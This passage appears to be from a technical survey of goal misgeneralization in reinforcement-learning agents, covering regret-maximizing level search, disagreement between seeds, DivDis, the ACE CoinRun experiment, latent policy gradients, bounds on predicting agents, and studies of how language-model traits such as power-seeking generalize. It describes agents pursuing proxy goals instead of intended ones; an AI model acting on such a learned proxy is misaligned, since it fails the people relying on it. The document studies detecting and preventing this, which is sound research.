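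$$\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{deploy}})-V^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{deploy}})=G^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{deploy}})\le\max_{\Lambda}G^R(\pi;\Lambda)\le\varepsilon.$$

Neither the proxy nor $\alpha$ appears in the bound. With a tolerance of 0.03, ordinary training on the original fork could produce an agent that always goes right, but minimax training couldn't.

The theorem doesn't show that training can reach a small worst-case regret, and it assumes a perfect adversary. If the adversary only gets within $\delta$ of the worst case, the agent may fall short by $\varepsilon+\delta$.

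The guarantee also weakens when the agent can't see everything. Suppose a curtain hides both ends of the corridor in a few levels. No policy can keep its regret below 0.5 on all of these levels, since the coin could be on either side. The minimax objective then gives the agent no reason to get its regret below 0.5 on the other levels, so it could go the wrong way half the time even when the coin is visible on the left. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a refined version of the objective could fix this.

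An adversary that maximizes regret avoids unsolvable levels, because their regret is 0. An adversary that instead looks for levels with a low return could choose mazes where the cheese is out of reach. Every policy gets nothing in such a maze, so the agent learns nothing. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried the low-return objective, the agents failed to become capable on any kind of level.

### Replaying and editing levels

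No practical algorithm can check every distribution over levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two approximations that keep a buffer of 4,096 levels with high estimated regret.

Prioritized level replay alternates between two kinds of cycle. In one, it draws new levels from the training distribution, runs the current agent on them without training it, and estimates the agent's regret on each level. In the other, it trains the agent on levels from a buffer and updates their regret estimates. The buffer keeps the levels with the highest estimates. The method can make a rare level common in training, but only after it has drawn that level once.

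After each round of training on the buffer, ACCEL ("adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels") also makes 12 small random changes to each level used in that round and estimates the agent's regret on the edited levels. In the main experiments, these edits could add or remove walls and move the mouse's starting point, but not the cheese. ACCEL could therefore make many variants of a distinguishing level but couldn't turn an ordinary level into one.

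Both methods need the best possible return on a level to calculate regret. The "oracle-latest" estimator computes this return exactly with a graph algorithm and subtracts the current agent's average return. The "max-latest" estimator replaces the exact value with the highest return that any episode on the level has achieved so far. This estimator works in any environment, but it can miss a proxy that the agent follows consistently. If a mouse has gone to the corner in every episode on a level and never found the cheese, the highest return and the current return are both 0, so the estimated regret is also 0.

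### Where the search succeeded and where it failed

With one exception, the adversary picked distinguishing levels more often than the training distribution produced them in all three mazes. The paper shows the size of the increase only in a graph, but the increase clearly affected the agents. In Cheese in the Corner, both methods prevented goal misgeneralization when 1% of the training levels were distinguishing, whereas domain randomization needed about 10%.

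ACCEL with exact regret did best and was robust in every environment at every positive $\alpha$ tested, down to 0.00001. In the two cheese mazes, a full run at that lowest $\alpha$ would draw only about 16 distinguishing levels from the training distribution, assuming one new level per parallel copy of the environment in each cycle. ACCEL presumably succeeded there because its editing could fill the buffer with variants of those few levels. Prioritized level replay with the sampled estimator was the least robust combination.

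The exception was Keys and Chests with the sampled estimator, where the adversary no longer favoured distinguishing levels and ACCEL did worse than domain randomization. Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute this to the scarcity of chests in the distinguishing levels, which makes the agent unlikely to get a high return by chance. Suppose a level has ten keys and three chests, and the agent has never opened more than one chest there because it spends its time on keys. The estimator treats one chest as the best possible result and calculates a regret of about 0 instead of about 2. Meanwhile, lucky episodes on levels with many chests raise the regret estimates there, so the search favours the wrong levels. Editing can make this worse by producing more of those levels.

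Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested a version of ACCEL whose edits could move the cheese to a random square. It filled the buffer with distinguishing levels even when the training distribution contained none ($\alpha=0$), and they report that ACCEL can prevent goal misgeneralization in this case if its edits can create such levels. In another version, the last edit put the cheese back in the corner with probability $1-\alpha$. This version did worse than one that never moved the cheese, probably because most of its edited copies of distinguishing levels were no longer distinguishing.

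The success at $\alpha=0$ depends somewhat more on a list of proxies than it appears to. In Keys and Chests, the unrestricted edit made either keys or chests scarce with equal probability, and the researchers wrote it knowing that this was the difference that mattered. A designer without that knowledge could let the edits change everything the level generator controls, but the search would then have far more levels to cover, and nobody has tested how well it would do in these mazes.

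### Using the discovered levels as a measurement

Abdel Sadek and colleagues train on the levels they discover, but a designer could also use those levels to measure ambiguity. The designer would train an agent in the ordinary way, then run the search without training the agent further. They would compare the agent's average regret on the training distribution with the highest regret the search finds. For an agent that always goes right in the fork, these are 0.02 and 1. A large gap means that training left room for a serious mistake. The designer could look at what the worst levels have in common, notice that the coin is always on the left, and identify the proxy. They could then also use $\alpha$ and the other measures.

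The results of a search for high-regret levels depend on how much the agent has been trained. An untrained agent has high regret on almost every solvable level, so the search would return levels of every kind. A partly trained agent can also have high regret because a maze is hard, so someone has to check whether it got lost or went confidently to the wrong place. If training continues on the levels the search finds, the agent may learn the intended goal, and its regret on them would disappear.

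Like a behavioural probe, the search tests a single agent, so it will find nothing if that agent happened to learn the intended goal.

The search also requires a correct reward on levels nobody has looked at. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume this but acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in unusual situations. If human raters gave a high score to advice on shoplifting, as may have happened with InstructGPT, that answer would have little regret, so the search would miss it.

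A revealing situation can also lie inside an ordinary training level, in a place the agent rarely reaches. *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (Volodin, Wichers and Nixon, 2020) gives an example in which an informative state lies at the end of a chain of $n$ correct choices. An agent that chooses at random gets there with probability roughly $1/2^n$, so its data favour a spurious explanation of the reward. The paper's method fits a causal model to the agent's experience, then rewards the agent for testing it. For instance, if the model predicts that one feature raises another, the agent earns a reward for making the first high while the second is low. In a small grid world with keys, chests and a lamp, this produced better causal models than data from random behaviour or from an agent trained on the environment's own reward. But the researchers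 designed the features by hand, and the method can only test explanations built from those features.

### Disagreement between seeds

A designer who can't calculate regret on levels outside the training distribution can still train several agents that differ only in their seed and record how often they make different choices on those levels. This requires neither a reward on those levels nor a list of proxies. If agents that did equally well in training behave differently on the new levels, training didn't determine what to do there.

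The idea comes from supervised learning. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) retrained models with different seeds in several domains. The models could perform equally well on the usual test set but differently on data from another distribution.

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) applied this to the maze in which agents trained to reach a yellow line later preferred a yellow gem to a red line. It first identified a weakness in the original experiment by Langosco and colleagues. The game shrinks each picture before the network receives it. In the largest mazes, this erased the line about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time, so some of the agents that chose the gem may not have been able to see the line.

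Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a 5-by-5 maze with clearly visible objects. Training one agent in it took about 40 GPU minutes, down from 40 GPU hours. They trained more than 1,000 agents and tested them in over 10 million episodes. An agent heading for one object stepped on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so they treated choosing an object in 80% of episodes as a full preference. They also recorded how many steps each agent took. A trained agent typically needed 4 and a random one 96, so agents that had lost their skill were easy to recognize.

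The first 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most strongly preferred the gem, and a few had no preference. When the line was green, many agents chose the line while others still chose the gem, and most kept their skill. A designer who tested only the red line would have found little disagreement and might have concluded that agents learn colour, but the green line showed that training had left the goal much more ambiguous than that.

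The explanation was that agents could rely on a single colour channel, a proxy that wasn't on the original list of "colour" and "shape". The network receives separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is bright in both red and green, so during training an agent could find the yellow line through either channel. An agent that relied on green would find a green line easily but might not notice a red one. On black backgrounds, which removed a colour bias in the usual wall textures, agents split roughly evenly between preferring a red line and preferring a green one. That preference accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

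Disagreement also appeared where the researchers expected none. They trained another 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, so only one channel contained the line. When these agents were given a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued each. Ramanauskas and Şimşek have no explanation for this, but it shows that the method can reveal an ambiguity nobody had predicted.

### When all the agents agree

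Suppose ten agents train on the same fork levels, and each consistently goes either to the coin or to the right. On levels with the coin on the left, we can calculate how often two different agents picked at random go different ways. Disagreement is much stronger evidence that the goal is ambiguous than agreement is that it's unambiguous.

| Agents that go to the coin | Agents that go right | Chance that two agents disagree | Misgeneralization rate per agent |
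|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 9 | 1 | 0.20 | 10% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.56 | 50% |
| 1 | 9 | 0.20 | 90% |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 100% |

Disagreement is 0 both when every agent is right and when every agent is wrong. The second case is realistic because agents trained with different seeds still share the same network design, training algorithm and available levels, along with any bias these produce. Three research groups trained CoinRun agents with the coin at the far end, and all three groups' agents ran past the coin when it was moved. Comparing those agents would have suggested the goal was clear.

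A handful of seeds can also miss rare outcomes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line and gave them 11 choices between objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. If such agents occur once in 512 runs, ten runs have only a 2% chance of including one. A 95% chance would take about 1,530 runs, or roughly 1,000 GPU hours even in the small maze. The rate is very uncertain because it comes from a single agent that the researchers found by searching the results for oddities.

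Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider such experiments infeasible for the largest AI models. They cite Sellam and colleagues, who found similar variation between seeds in language models, including outliers on a test of gender bias. This is evidence that the choice of seed matters outside mazes too, but the test didn't measure goals.

Disagreement between agents doesn't always reflect different goals either. When the line in the first maze was blue, some agents lost much of their skill, and two agents that navigate poorly can easily end up in different places even if they have the same goal. The check on episode length is therefore necessary.

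### Training models to disagree

If separate training runs share a bias, one can add pressure against it. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) does this for image and text classification, where a problem similar to goal ambiguity arises. In one set of chest X-rays, for example, many patients with a collapsed lung already had a drain to treat it, so a classifier could learn to look for the drain instead of the disease.

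Their method, DivDis, uses one network with several outputs, called heads. Each head must classify the labelled training data correctly, but the heads also train on unlabelled data from the target distribution, where the competing explanations come apart. With $f_i$ for the predictions of head $i$, the network minimizes

$$\sum_i\mathcal L_{\text{train}}(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\ne j}I(f_i;f_j)+\lambda_2\sum_i\mathcal L_{\text{reg}}(f_i).$$

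The first term is the error on the training data. The second is the mutual information between the heads' predictions on the unlabelled data, and minimizing it makes those predictions more independent. The third is optional and discourages a head from giving the same answer for every input. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between the terms.

Lee and colleagues chose mutual information because simply rewarding disagreement could produce two heads that use the same feature but always give opposite answers. The method penalizes such a pair because its mutual information is high, as it is for the two rewards in the fork when every coin is on the left.

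After training, a person labels a few of the examples the heads disagree on most, and the method keeps the head that gets the most right. People can also inspect which part of an image each head relies on.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on bird pictures, with every training image showing either a waterbird on water or a land bird on land. They measured accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background. All the methods below had two heads or two models.

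| Method | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|
| Two independently trained models, combined | 34.8% |
| Two independently trained models, better one selected with labels | 36.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

Selecting the better of two ordinary models hardly helped, which suggests that both relied on the background. This is direct evidence of the shared bias that makes agreement between seeds hard to trust. In another test, each example joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, and either one was enough to predict the training label. DivDis reached over 75% accuracy on new combinations where the photograph determined the label, while methods that learn a single function did no better than chance. As Lee and colleagues weakened the correlation in the training data, ordinary training came to match DivDis.

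DivDis doesn't always outperform other methods. On a dataset of faces, its accuracy on the worst group was 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for a competing method whose settings were chosen using group labels. When the settings were chosen by average accuracy instead, DivDis still had 55.0% and the competing method fell to 40.6%.

One could measure ambiguity by how much two models can disagree on unlabelled levels while both stay within some error $\varepsilon$ on the training levels. Lee and colleagues define the set of all models within that error, and treat two of them as equivalent if they give the same answers on the unlabelled data. This resembles the set of goals consistent with training, but it doesn't require anyone to write down a family of goals first. In the original fork, a model that always goes right is in the set if $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.02, and it disagrees with a coin-seeking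 model on every left-coin level.

The greatest possible disagreement among models that fit the training levels would nearly always be high, because a large enough network can fit those levels and do almost anything elsewhere. DivDis finds only a few of these models, and which ones it finds depends on the number of heads and the weights in the formula. Disagreement between seeds can underestimate ambiguity because the runs share a bias, whereas forced disagreement can overestimate it by producing models that ordinary training would never reach. A designer could reasonably measure both, since a large gap would indicate that the agreement between seeds comes from the training method and not from the levels.

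### Two reward hypotheses in CoinRun

Reinforcement learning complicates this because an agent's behaviour determines which situations it meets. Armstrong and colleagues wrote in 2023 that, to their knowledge, nobody had applied diversification to reinforcement learning before. Their algorithm, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), looks for several reward functions, rather than several policies, that fit the training data.

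The experiment started with an agent trained on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the right end. The agent then explored 50 levels with random coin positions and no reward information, moving mainly right and saving images from the first 50 steps of each level. ACE compared these images with the earlier rewarded and unrewarded situations and produced two hypotheses about the reward, one corresponding to reaching the right end and the other to getting the coin.

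A "prudent" agent maximized the average of the two. For another agent, a person looked at one typical high-scoring image for each hypothesis and picked the correct hypothesis, providing a single bit of feedback. That agent then trained for 100,000 steps on the new kind of level, using the chosen hypothesis as its reward. Armstrong and colleagues tested the agents on 50,000 levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
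|---|---|
| Random rightward movement | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both hypotheses | 65.42% |
| ACE, hypothesis chosen by a person | 71.70% |

Armstrong and colleagues describe the last result as a more than fourfold improvement, because it is 16.20 percentage points above random rightward movement, compared with 3.63 points for the standard agent. The ACE agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. Applying the earlier correction for accidental success, with the same assumed ceiling of 95%, implies that it pursued the coin in about a third of episodes. This is only a rough comparison, because the remaining failures may also be due to poor navigation. In a recorded episode, the ACE agent turns back for a coin while the standard agent keeps jumping against the right-hand wall.

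These are the developers' own results for a proprietary algorithm, and the paper doesn't describe how ACE generates its hypotheses in enough detail for others to repeat the experiment. No independent test seems to have appeared. The paper's title calls goal misgeneralization in CoinRun solved, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

Still, the person in the experiment only had to recognize the correct answer when shown two images, which is much easier than thinking of "go right" in advance. But the method needs to produce the right pair of hypotheses. If both had been versions of "go right", the person's choice would have been useless.

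### Levels nobody can generate

All these methods depend on a supply of levels where the intended goal and a proxy reward different behaviour. The adversary's level space must include such levels, agents trained with different seeds can reveal different learned goals only on them, and DivDis and ACE need them as unlabelled data. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume that the agent can train on these distinguishing levels once the search has found them, but not that anyone knows the proxy.

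None of these methods can help in the fork with a lamp over every coin if no edit can move the lamp and the coin separately. An agent that has learned to go to the lamp has no regret on any level the search can reach. It also makes the same choices there as an agent that goes to the coin, so neither retraining with more seeds nor training models to disagree can distinguish the two goals.

No amount of computing power changes this, because the lemma by Friedl and colleagues applies to any collection of training levels on which the two goals have the same best policies. Levels from other sources can help. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention simulators and generative models of environments, which might produce a corridor with the lamp in the wrong place by accident. A broader generator rules out more proxies, but there may still be others that differ from the intended goal only on levels it doesn't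 produce.

For cases where every available level is non-distinguishing, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to work by Trinh and colleagues, who study agents that detect unfamiliar situations in deployment and ask an expert what to do, with a penalty for asking. Such an agent could stop when it first sees a lamp without a coin, if it recognizes that the situation is unusual.

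## Can the learned goal be predicted before training?

Some goals are easier for networks to learn than others, and metrics computed from the levels alone don't capture this. A designer could instead use the behavior of already trained agents to predict what the next agent will do. Brown and Young tried this with about 300 small maze agents, and their predictions for held-out agents were much better than guessing. However, the method requires training many other agents first, and nobody has tested it outside these mazes.

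### 298 agents and 276 pairs of objects

Each maze is an 8-by-8 grid in which every square has a 20% chance of being a wall. In the simplest training, the maze contains one object, which always has the same colour and shape, such as a red cross. The agent sees the maze as a picture. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the object and a penalty of 0.1 for each step that doesn't reach it. A training stage lasts 3 million steps.

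Brown and Young used three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring), which make 12 possible objects, and trained one agent on each. They then copied each agent eight times and trained every copy for a second stage on one of the red or black objects. That gave 96 two-stage agents and 108 in total. They trained another 190 agents for pipelines (the sequences of stages agents go through) with distractors, which are objects that earn no reward.

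An agent that has seen only red crosses in training could have learned to go to crosses, to red things, or to anything that isn't a wall. To find out which, Brown and Young put each agent in mazes with two different objects and recorded which it reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. The test objects also included one colour (green) and two shapes (a circle and a hollow diamond) that had never been goals. The 24 objects form 276 pairs, and each agent played 100 episodes with every pair, for a total of about 8.2 million episodes across all agents.

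The 108 agents trained without distractors had never had to choose between objects, and the others had met at most two of the 276 pairs, so their choices might have been erratic. Brown and Young checked this with Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Each object gets a score $V$ for a given agent, and the agent should pick object $A$ over object $B$ with probability

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(V_A-V_B)/400}}.$$

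They fitted the scores to three-quarters of an agent's pairs and predicted the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the agent's preferred object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. These predictions were based on the agent's other choices, so the result shows only that the agents had fairly consistent preferences. It does not measure how accurately an agent's choices can be predicted from its training.

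### What the agents came to prefer

Two of the one-stage agents illustrate why the training levels alone aren't enough to predict the learned goal. The agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects. The agent trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. The two training distributions are equally ambiguous between colour and shape. Every training level has just one object with both features, so the distinguishing fraction $\alpha$ is 0 for both "go to red things" and "go to that shape" in each distribution.

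Across all 12 one-stage agents, the cross most strongly attracted the agents trained on it, and black was the weakest feature. The walls are black too, so black may be a poor cue for finding an object.

Agents that trained in two stages also kept some preferences from the first. An agent that learned to reach a blue diamond and then a cross still valued blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger in the second stage, and the agent learned much less about whatever was new. For example, after training on red crosses, an agent that had already learned to reach a red object of another shape valued crosses far less than an agent that had trained on red crosses from the start. The order of the stages therefore mattered when the goals shared a feature, but Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when they didn't.

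### How latent policy gradients work

Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the agent's 4.8 million network weights with ten numbers and simulates how training would change them. A vector $\phi$ with ten entries describes each object, one entry for each of the four colours and six shapes. A red cross has a 1 for "red", a 1 for "cross" and 0 everywhere else. The ten latent numbers form a vector $w$, and the value of an object to the simulated agent is

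$$v(\phi)=\phi\cdot Sw.$$

$S$ is the saliency matrix. It determines how quickly the agent comes to value each feature, and how much learning about one feature spills over to another. The simulated agent then chooses between objects $a$ and $b$ according to their values, with "neither" fixed at a value of 0:

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{v(\phi_a)}}{e^{v(\phi_a)}+e^{v(\phi_b)}+1}.$$

To simulate a training stage, the method takes 100 steps of gradient ascent on $w$, meaning that each step moves $w$ in the direction that most quickly increases an objective. The objective is

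$$J=p+\tau\,h(p),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the simulated agent reaches the goal and $h(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$ is the entropy of that outcome. Without the entropy term, the value of the goal would keep growing. The constant $\tau$ stops it at $1/\tau$. A second stage begins with the $w$ that the first one produced.

If there is no distractor and each stage runs until the value stops changing, a single formula gives the result:

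$$w_{\text{after}}=w_{\text{before}}+\frac{1/\tau-\phi_g\cdot Sw_{\text{before}}}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi_g\rVert^2}\,S^{\top}\phi_g,$$

where $\phi_g$ is the goal object. Geometrically, the formula projects $w$ onto the nearest point where the goal has a value of $1/\tau$. The numerator is how much value the goal still lacks, so a goal that already looks attractive causes little learning. The factor $S^{\top}\phi_g$ divides the increase between the goal's features, with more going to the salient ones.

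Brown and Young fit $S$, $\tau$ and the starting value of $w$ to the behaviour of real agents, adjusting them until the simulated choices match the recorded ones as closely as possible. $S$ has 55 adjustable entries, so there are 57 fitted numbers in all, and every agent shares them. The fitted $\tau$ is 0.698, so training stops when the goal's value reaches 1.43. At that value, the simulated agent reaches a lone goal about 81% of the time.

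Applying the formula to the fitted numbers gives the following feature values. An object's value is the sum of its colour and shape values.

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.11 | −0.27 | −0.65 |
| Red cross | −0.19 | 1.63 | −0.75 |
| Red diamond | 0.67 | −0.71 | 0.76 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.15 | 0.28 | 0.71 |

After training on red crosses alone, the simulated agent assigns most of the value to shape. When offered a blue cross and a red diamond, it goes to the cross 56% of the time, the diamond 12% and neither 32%.

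The last row reproduces what happened to the real agents with a shared feature. The simulated agent already values red when the second stage begins, so the value of a red cross only has to rise modestly to reach 1.43, and crosses end up at 0.28 instead of 1.63. Brown and Young point out the resemblance to the Rescorla-Wagner model of animal conditioning. In that model, an animal that already expects food when it sees a light learns little about a tone that accompanies the light.

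The formula is less accurate for the agent trained on red diamonds. It predicts a nearly even choice between a red cross and a blue diamond, at 35% and 29%, but the agent clearly favoured red. Only one agent was trained on red diamonds alone, so we can't tell whether the formula is wrong about diamonds or this agent was unusual.

Distractors change how the simulated agent divides credit among features. Suppose the goal is a red cross and the distractor is a red plus. Each update strengthens the agent's preference for the goal's features and weakens its preference for the distractor's, so the two effects on red partly cancel. The preference for red grows only in proportion to how often the agent reaches neither object. Once the agent nearly always reaches one of them, further training can still teach it to prefer crosses to pluses but barely changes its preference for red.

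### How accurate the predictions are

Brown and Young measure error with the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the predicted and observed choices, which is 0 for a perfect prediction. They compare their model with simpler ones. The memoryless model uses only the last training stage, and the simultaneous model treats all stages as if they had happened at once. Another version restricts $S$ so that learning about one feature can't affect any other. The uniform model gives each of the three outcomes a probability of one third.

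| Model | All agents fitted | A quarter of pipelines held out | Fitted on one-stage, tested on two-stage | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Simultaneous | 0.153 | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| No effects between features | 0.177 | 0.179 | 0.207 | 0.176 |
| Memoryless | 0.204 | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Uniform | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

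The error hardly grows when Brown and Young hold out a quarter of the pipelines, so the 57 numbers don't just encode the individual agents. The two transfer tests in the last columns are harder because the held-out pipelines are of a different kind from the fitted ones. A model fitted only to one-stage agents still predicts two-stage agents with about half the error of guessing.

Dropping the earlier stage raises the error considerably, but ignoring the order of the stages makes little difference. On held-out pipelines, the simultaneous model's error is only 0.002 higher, and the standard error of each figure is about 0.003. Pooling the levels from both stages would therefore have lost little accuracy on average in these mazes, even though order clearly affected some pairs of goals. The gap is wider in the test on two-stage pipelines, where the model's training data included no two-stage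 agents.

No model of this type could reach an error of 0. Fitting a separate value for every feature to each agent's own choices still leaves an error of 0.125, and fitting a separate value for every object leaves 0.092. Latent policy gradients achieve about 89% of the improvement over guessing that is possible under the first limit.

Brown and Young also report that their model correctly identifies which object an agent reaches more often in 87.71% of cases when "neither" counts as an outcome, and in 79.03% when they consider only the episodes that ended at one of the objects. The lower figure is the better comparison for the 89.73% from the Elo scores, which also concerns choices between two objects. Predictions from an agent's training are therefore right about four times in five, compared with about nine times in ten for predictions from its other choices. The 79.03% is for agents whose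 data was used to fit the model, but the small increase in error for held-out pipelines suggests that accuracy would fall only slightly for new ones.

### What kind of prediction this is

The method predicts an agent's preferences before that agent trains, using only a description of its pipeline. But the predictions rely on the recorded behaviour of many other agents with the same network design and training algorithm, in the same kind of maze. Every held-out pipeline used colours and shapes that already appeared in the model's data from other pipelines. To predict what an agent would learn from a yellow star, Brown and Young would first have to train, or at least test, some agents with yellow objects and with stars.

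A fitted $S$ may also fail to carry over to a different network or game. Brown and Young attribute their agents' general preference for shape over colour to the known tendencies of convolutional networks, the type they used. A designer who expected the same preference in Langosco and colleagues' yellow-gem experiment would have been wrong.

Each pipeline has only one seed. Brown and Young argue that the many similar pipelines serve a similar purpose to repeated seeds. That is reasonable for the fitted averages, but it doesn't show how much two agents from the same pipeline would differ. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found large differences between such agents in their own maze. A prediction based on the pipeline is the same for every seed, so it can't capture these differences. They may cause some of the remaining error, and a better model of the pipeline wouldn't remove that part.

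The designer still has to choose the features. If every red cross in training had stood next to a lamp, a model that includes only colours and shapes would attribute whatever the agent had learned about the lamp to the cross and its colour. The method also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Brown and Young tried adding combinations of features, but this gave a higher error on held-out pipelines (0.164) than the simple sum. The version with combinations left out the effects between features to limit the number of parameters, so the comparison isn't quite a fair test of combinations.

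### Comparison with measures of the levels

When every training level has a single red cross, the distinguishing fraction, correlation and reward distances do not separate "go to crosses" from "go to red things". Latent policy gradients can still tell the two goals apart, because the saliency matrix contains information about the network.

To turn a predicted preference into a misgeneralization rate, the designer also has to specify the intended goal. For example, the simulated agent that trained on red crosses later chose between a blue cross and a red diamond. It goes to the wrong object in 12% of episodes if the designer wanted it to reach crosses, and in 56% if the designer wanted it to reach red things. The agent and levels are the same, but the rates differ because only the first goal matches what the network learns easily.

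However, latent policy gradients haven't been tested on the question that $\alpha$ was designed for. In these mazes, either every level in a stage has a distractor or none does. Brown and Young never mixed a few distinguishing levels into many ambiguous ones, so we don't know whether their model would predict that one maze needs 10% distinguishing levels and another only 1%. One could extend the objective $J$ by giving the levels with a distractor a weight of $\alpha$ and the others $1-\alpha$. The fitted matrix would then account for the differences in ease of learning that $\alpha$ leaves out, but nobody has tested this combination.

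### What can be ruled out without studying other agents

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how much an observer can work out about an agent's decisions in a new environment without knowing anything about its internal design. They assume the agent acts as if it had a world model and chose whatever that model predicts is best. They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the training environment, and that the observer can see the utility the agent is maximizing.

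Their running example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. In training, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure reading. Treatment 1 works for all of them and treatment 0 for half. The hospital wants to use the AI for patients on a second drug that gives everyone that reading. The other 60% of patients never had that reading in training, so the AI could believe anything about how they would respond if they did. If it believes that treatment 0 would work for all of them and treatment 1 for none, it expects treatment 0 to succeed for 80% of patients and treatment 1 for only 40%. If it believes the opposite, it expects 20% and 100%. The observer can conclude only that the AI's estimate of the advantage of treatment 1 lies between −0.4 and 0.8, so the observer can't rule out either treatment, even though treatment 1 did better in training among patients with that reading.

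Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a decision $d^*$ after someone fixes a variable $Z$ at the value $z$. If the agent has no other information about the case and the utility $Y$ is either 0 or 1, there must be some alternative $d$ for which

$$P_d(Y=1,Z=z)>P_{d^*}(Y=1,Z=z)+1-P_{d^*}(Z=z).$$

Here $P_d$ gives the probabilities in training when the agent makes decision $d$. The left side is the worst the agent could believe about $d$, and the right side is the best it could believe about $d^*$. With the same success rates, the observer could rule out treatment 0 if more than two-thirds of the training patients had the reading. None of these terms depends on what the agent chooses, so a designer with a simulator could calculate them before training, assuming the trained agent will be competent.

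In the forked corridor, the condition can rule out a right turn at a left-hand coin only if the coin is on the left in more than half of the training levels. This is because the agent might believe that some hidden circumstance both puts the coin on the left and makes going left earn reward. If the designer then moves the coin by hand, that circumstance might be absent. An observer who can exclude such hidden causes needs only one or more training levels with the coin on the left. Bellot and colleagues also obtain tighter bounds when the observer knows something about the causal structure, or when the agent is grounded in several environments.

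If the observer and the agent know only that something about certain variables will change, and not how, the observer can't rule out any decision by the agent, whatever it did in training. Partial information about the change isn't always enough either. Suppose the medical AI moves to an older population in which 90% of patients have the blood pressure reading, but nobody knows why. The best lower bounds that Bellot and colleagues derive for this case still leave both treatments possible.

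These results assume that the agent maximizes the observed utility. If it maximizes something else because of goal misgeneralization, Bellot and colleagues find that the observer can infer nothing about its choices in the new environment without an assumption about how its proxy relates to the intended goal. They then suppose that whenever a patient is healthy by the intended measure, there is at least a 90% chance that the AI's own measure agrees. The worst case for treatment 1 relative to treatment 0 is then −0.64, compared with −0.4 when the AI uses the intended measure and −1 when the observer knows nothing. The assumption narrows the range a little, but the observer needs a basis for the 90% figure. A designer can measure the agreement in training for a suspected proxy, but that doesn't predict whether the agent will learn that proxy.

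Because these bounds hold for any network design, they rule out little. Brown and Young get useful predictions for single-object training by adding evidence about how one kind of network learns.

### Predictions for language models

Similar work on language models mostly predicts traits, such as a tendency to seek power, rather than goals in the sense of a reward function. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, trained three models to show one trait at a time and measured how 23 others changed. They used both supervised training on 50 example answers and reinforcement learning with another model's score for the trait as the reward. In both cases, the best predictor of a model's side effects was how the same training changed the other models, with a rank correlation of 0.71 for supervised training and 0.63 for reinforcement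 learning. When they asked Claude Opus 5.5 to forecast the results of the supervised training from a description of the traits and the experiment, the correlation was at most about 0.35. As in the mazes, evidence from similar models was more useful than reasoning from the training task, and again there was only one seed per run.

What a language model has learned before reinforcement learning can also determine the outcome. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) used supervised training to give a small model two personas. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. After reinforcement learning on A questions alone, the model answered almost always as Alice, and its accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to 0, although the two sets of questions differed only in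 their labels. Barzdukas and colleagues also prove that, in an idealized mixture of fixed policies, if two policies earn the same highest reward, training increases the advantage of whichever was more common at the start. Even the random seed used in pretraining can matter. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026), models that differed only in that seed received identical supervised training, then scored between 0.30 and 0.54 on questions that combined two known facts. A designer who examined only the later training data would have predicted the same result for all of them.
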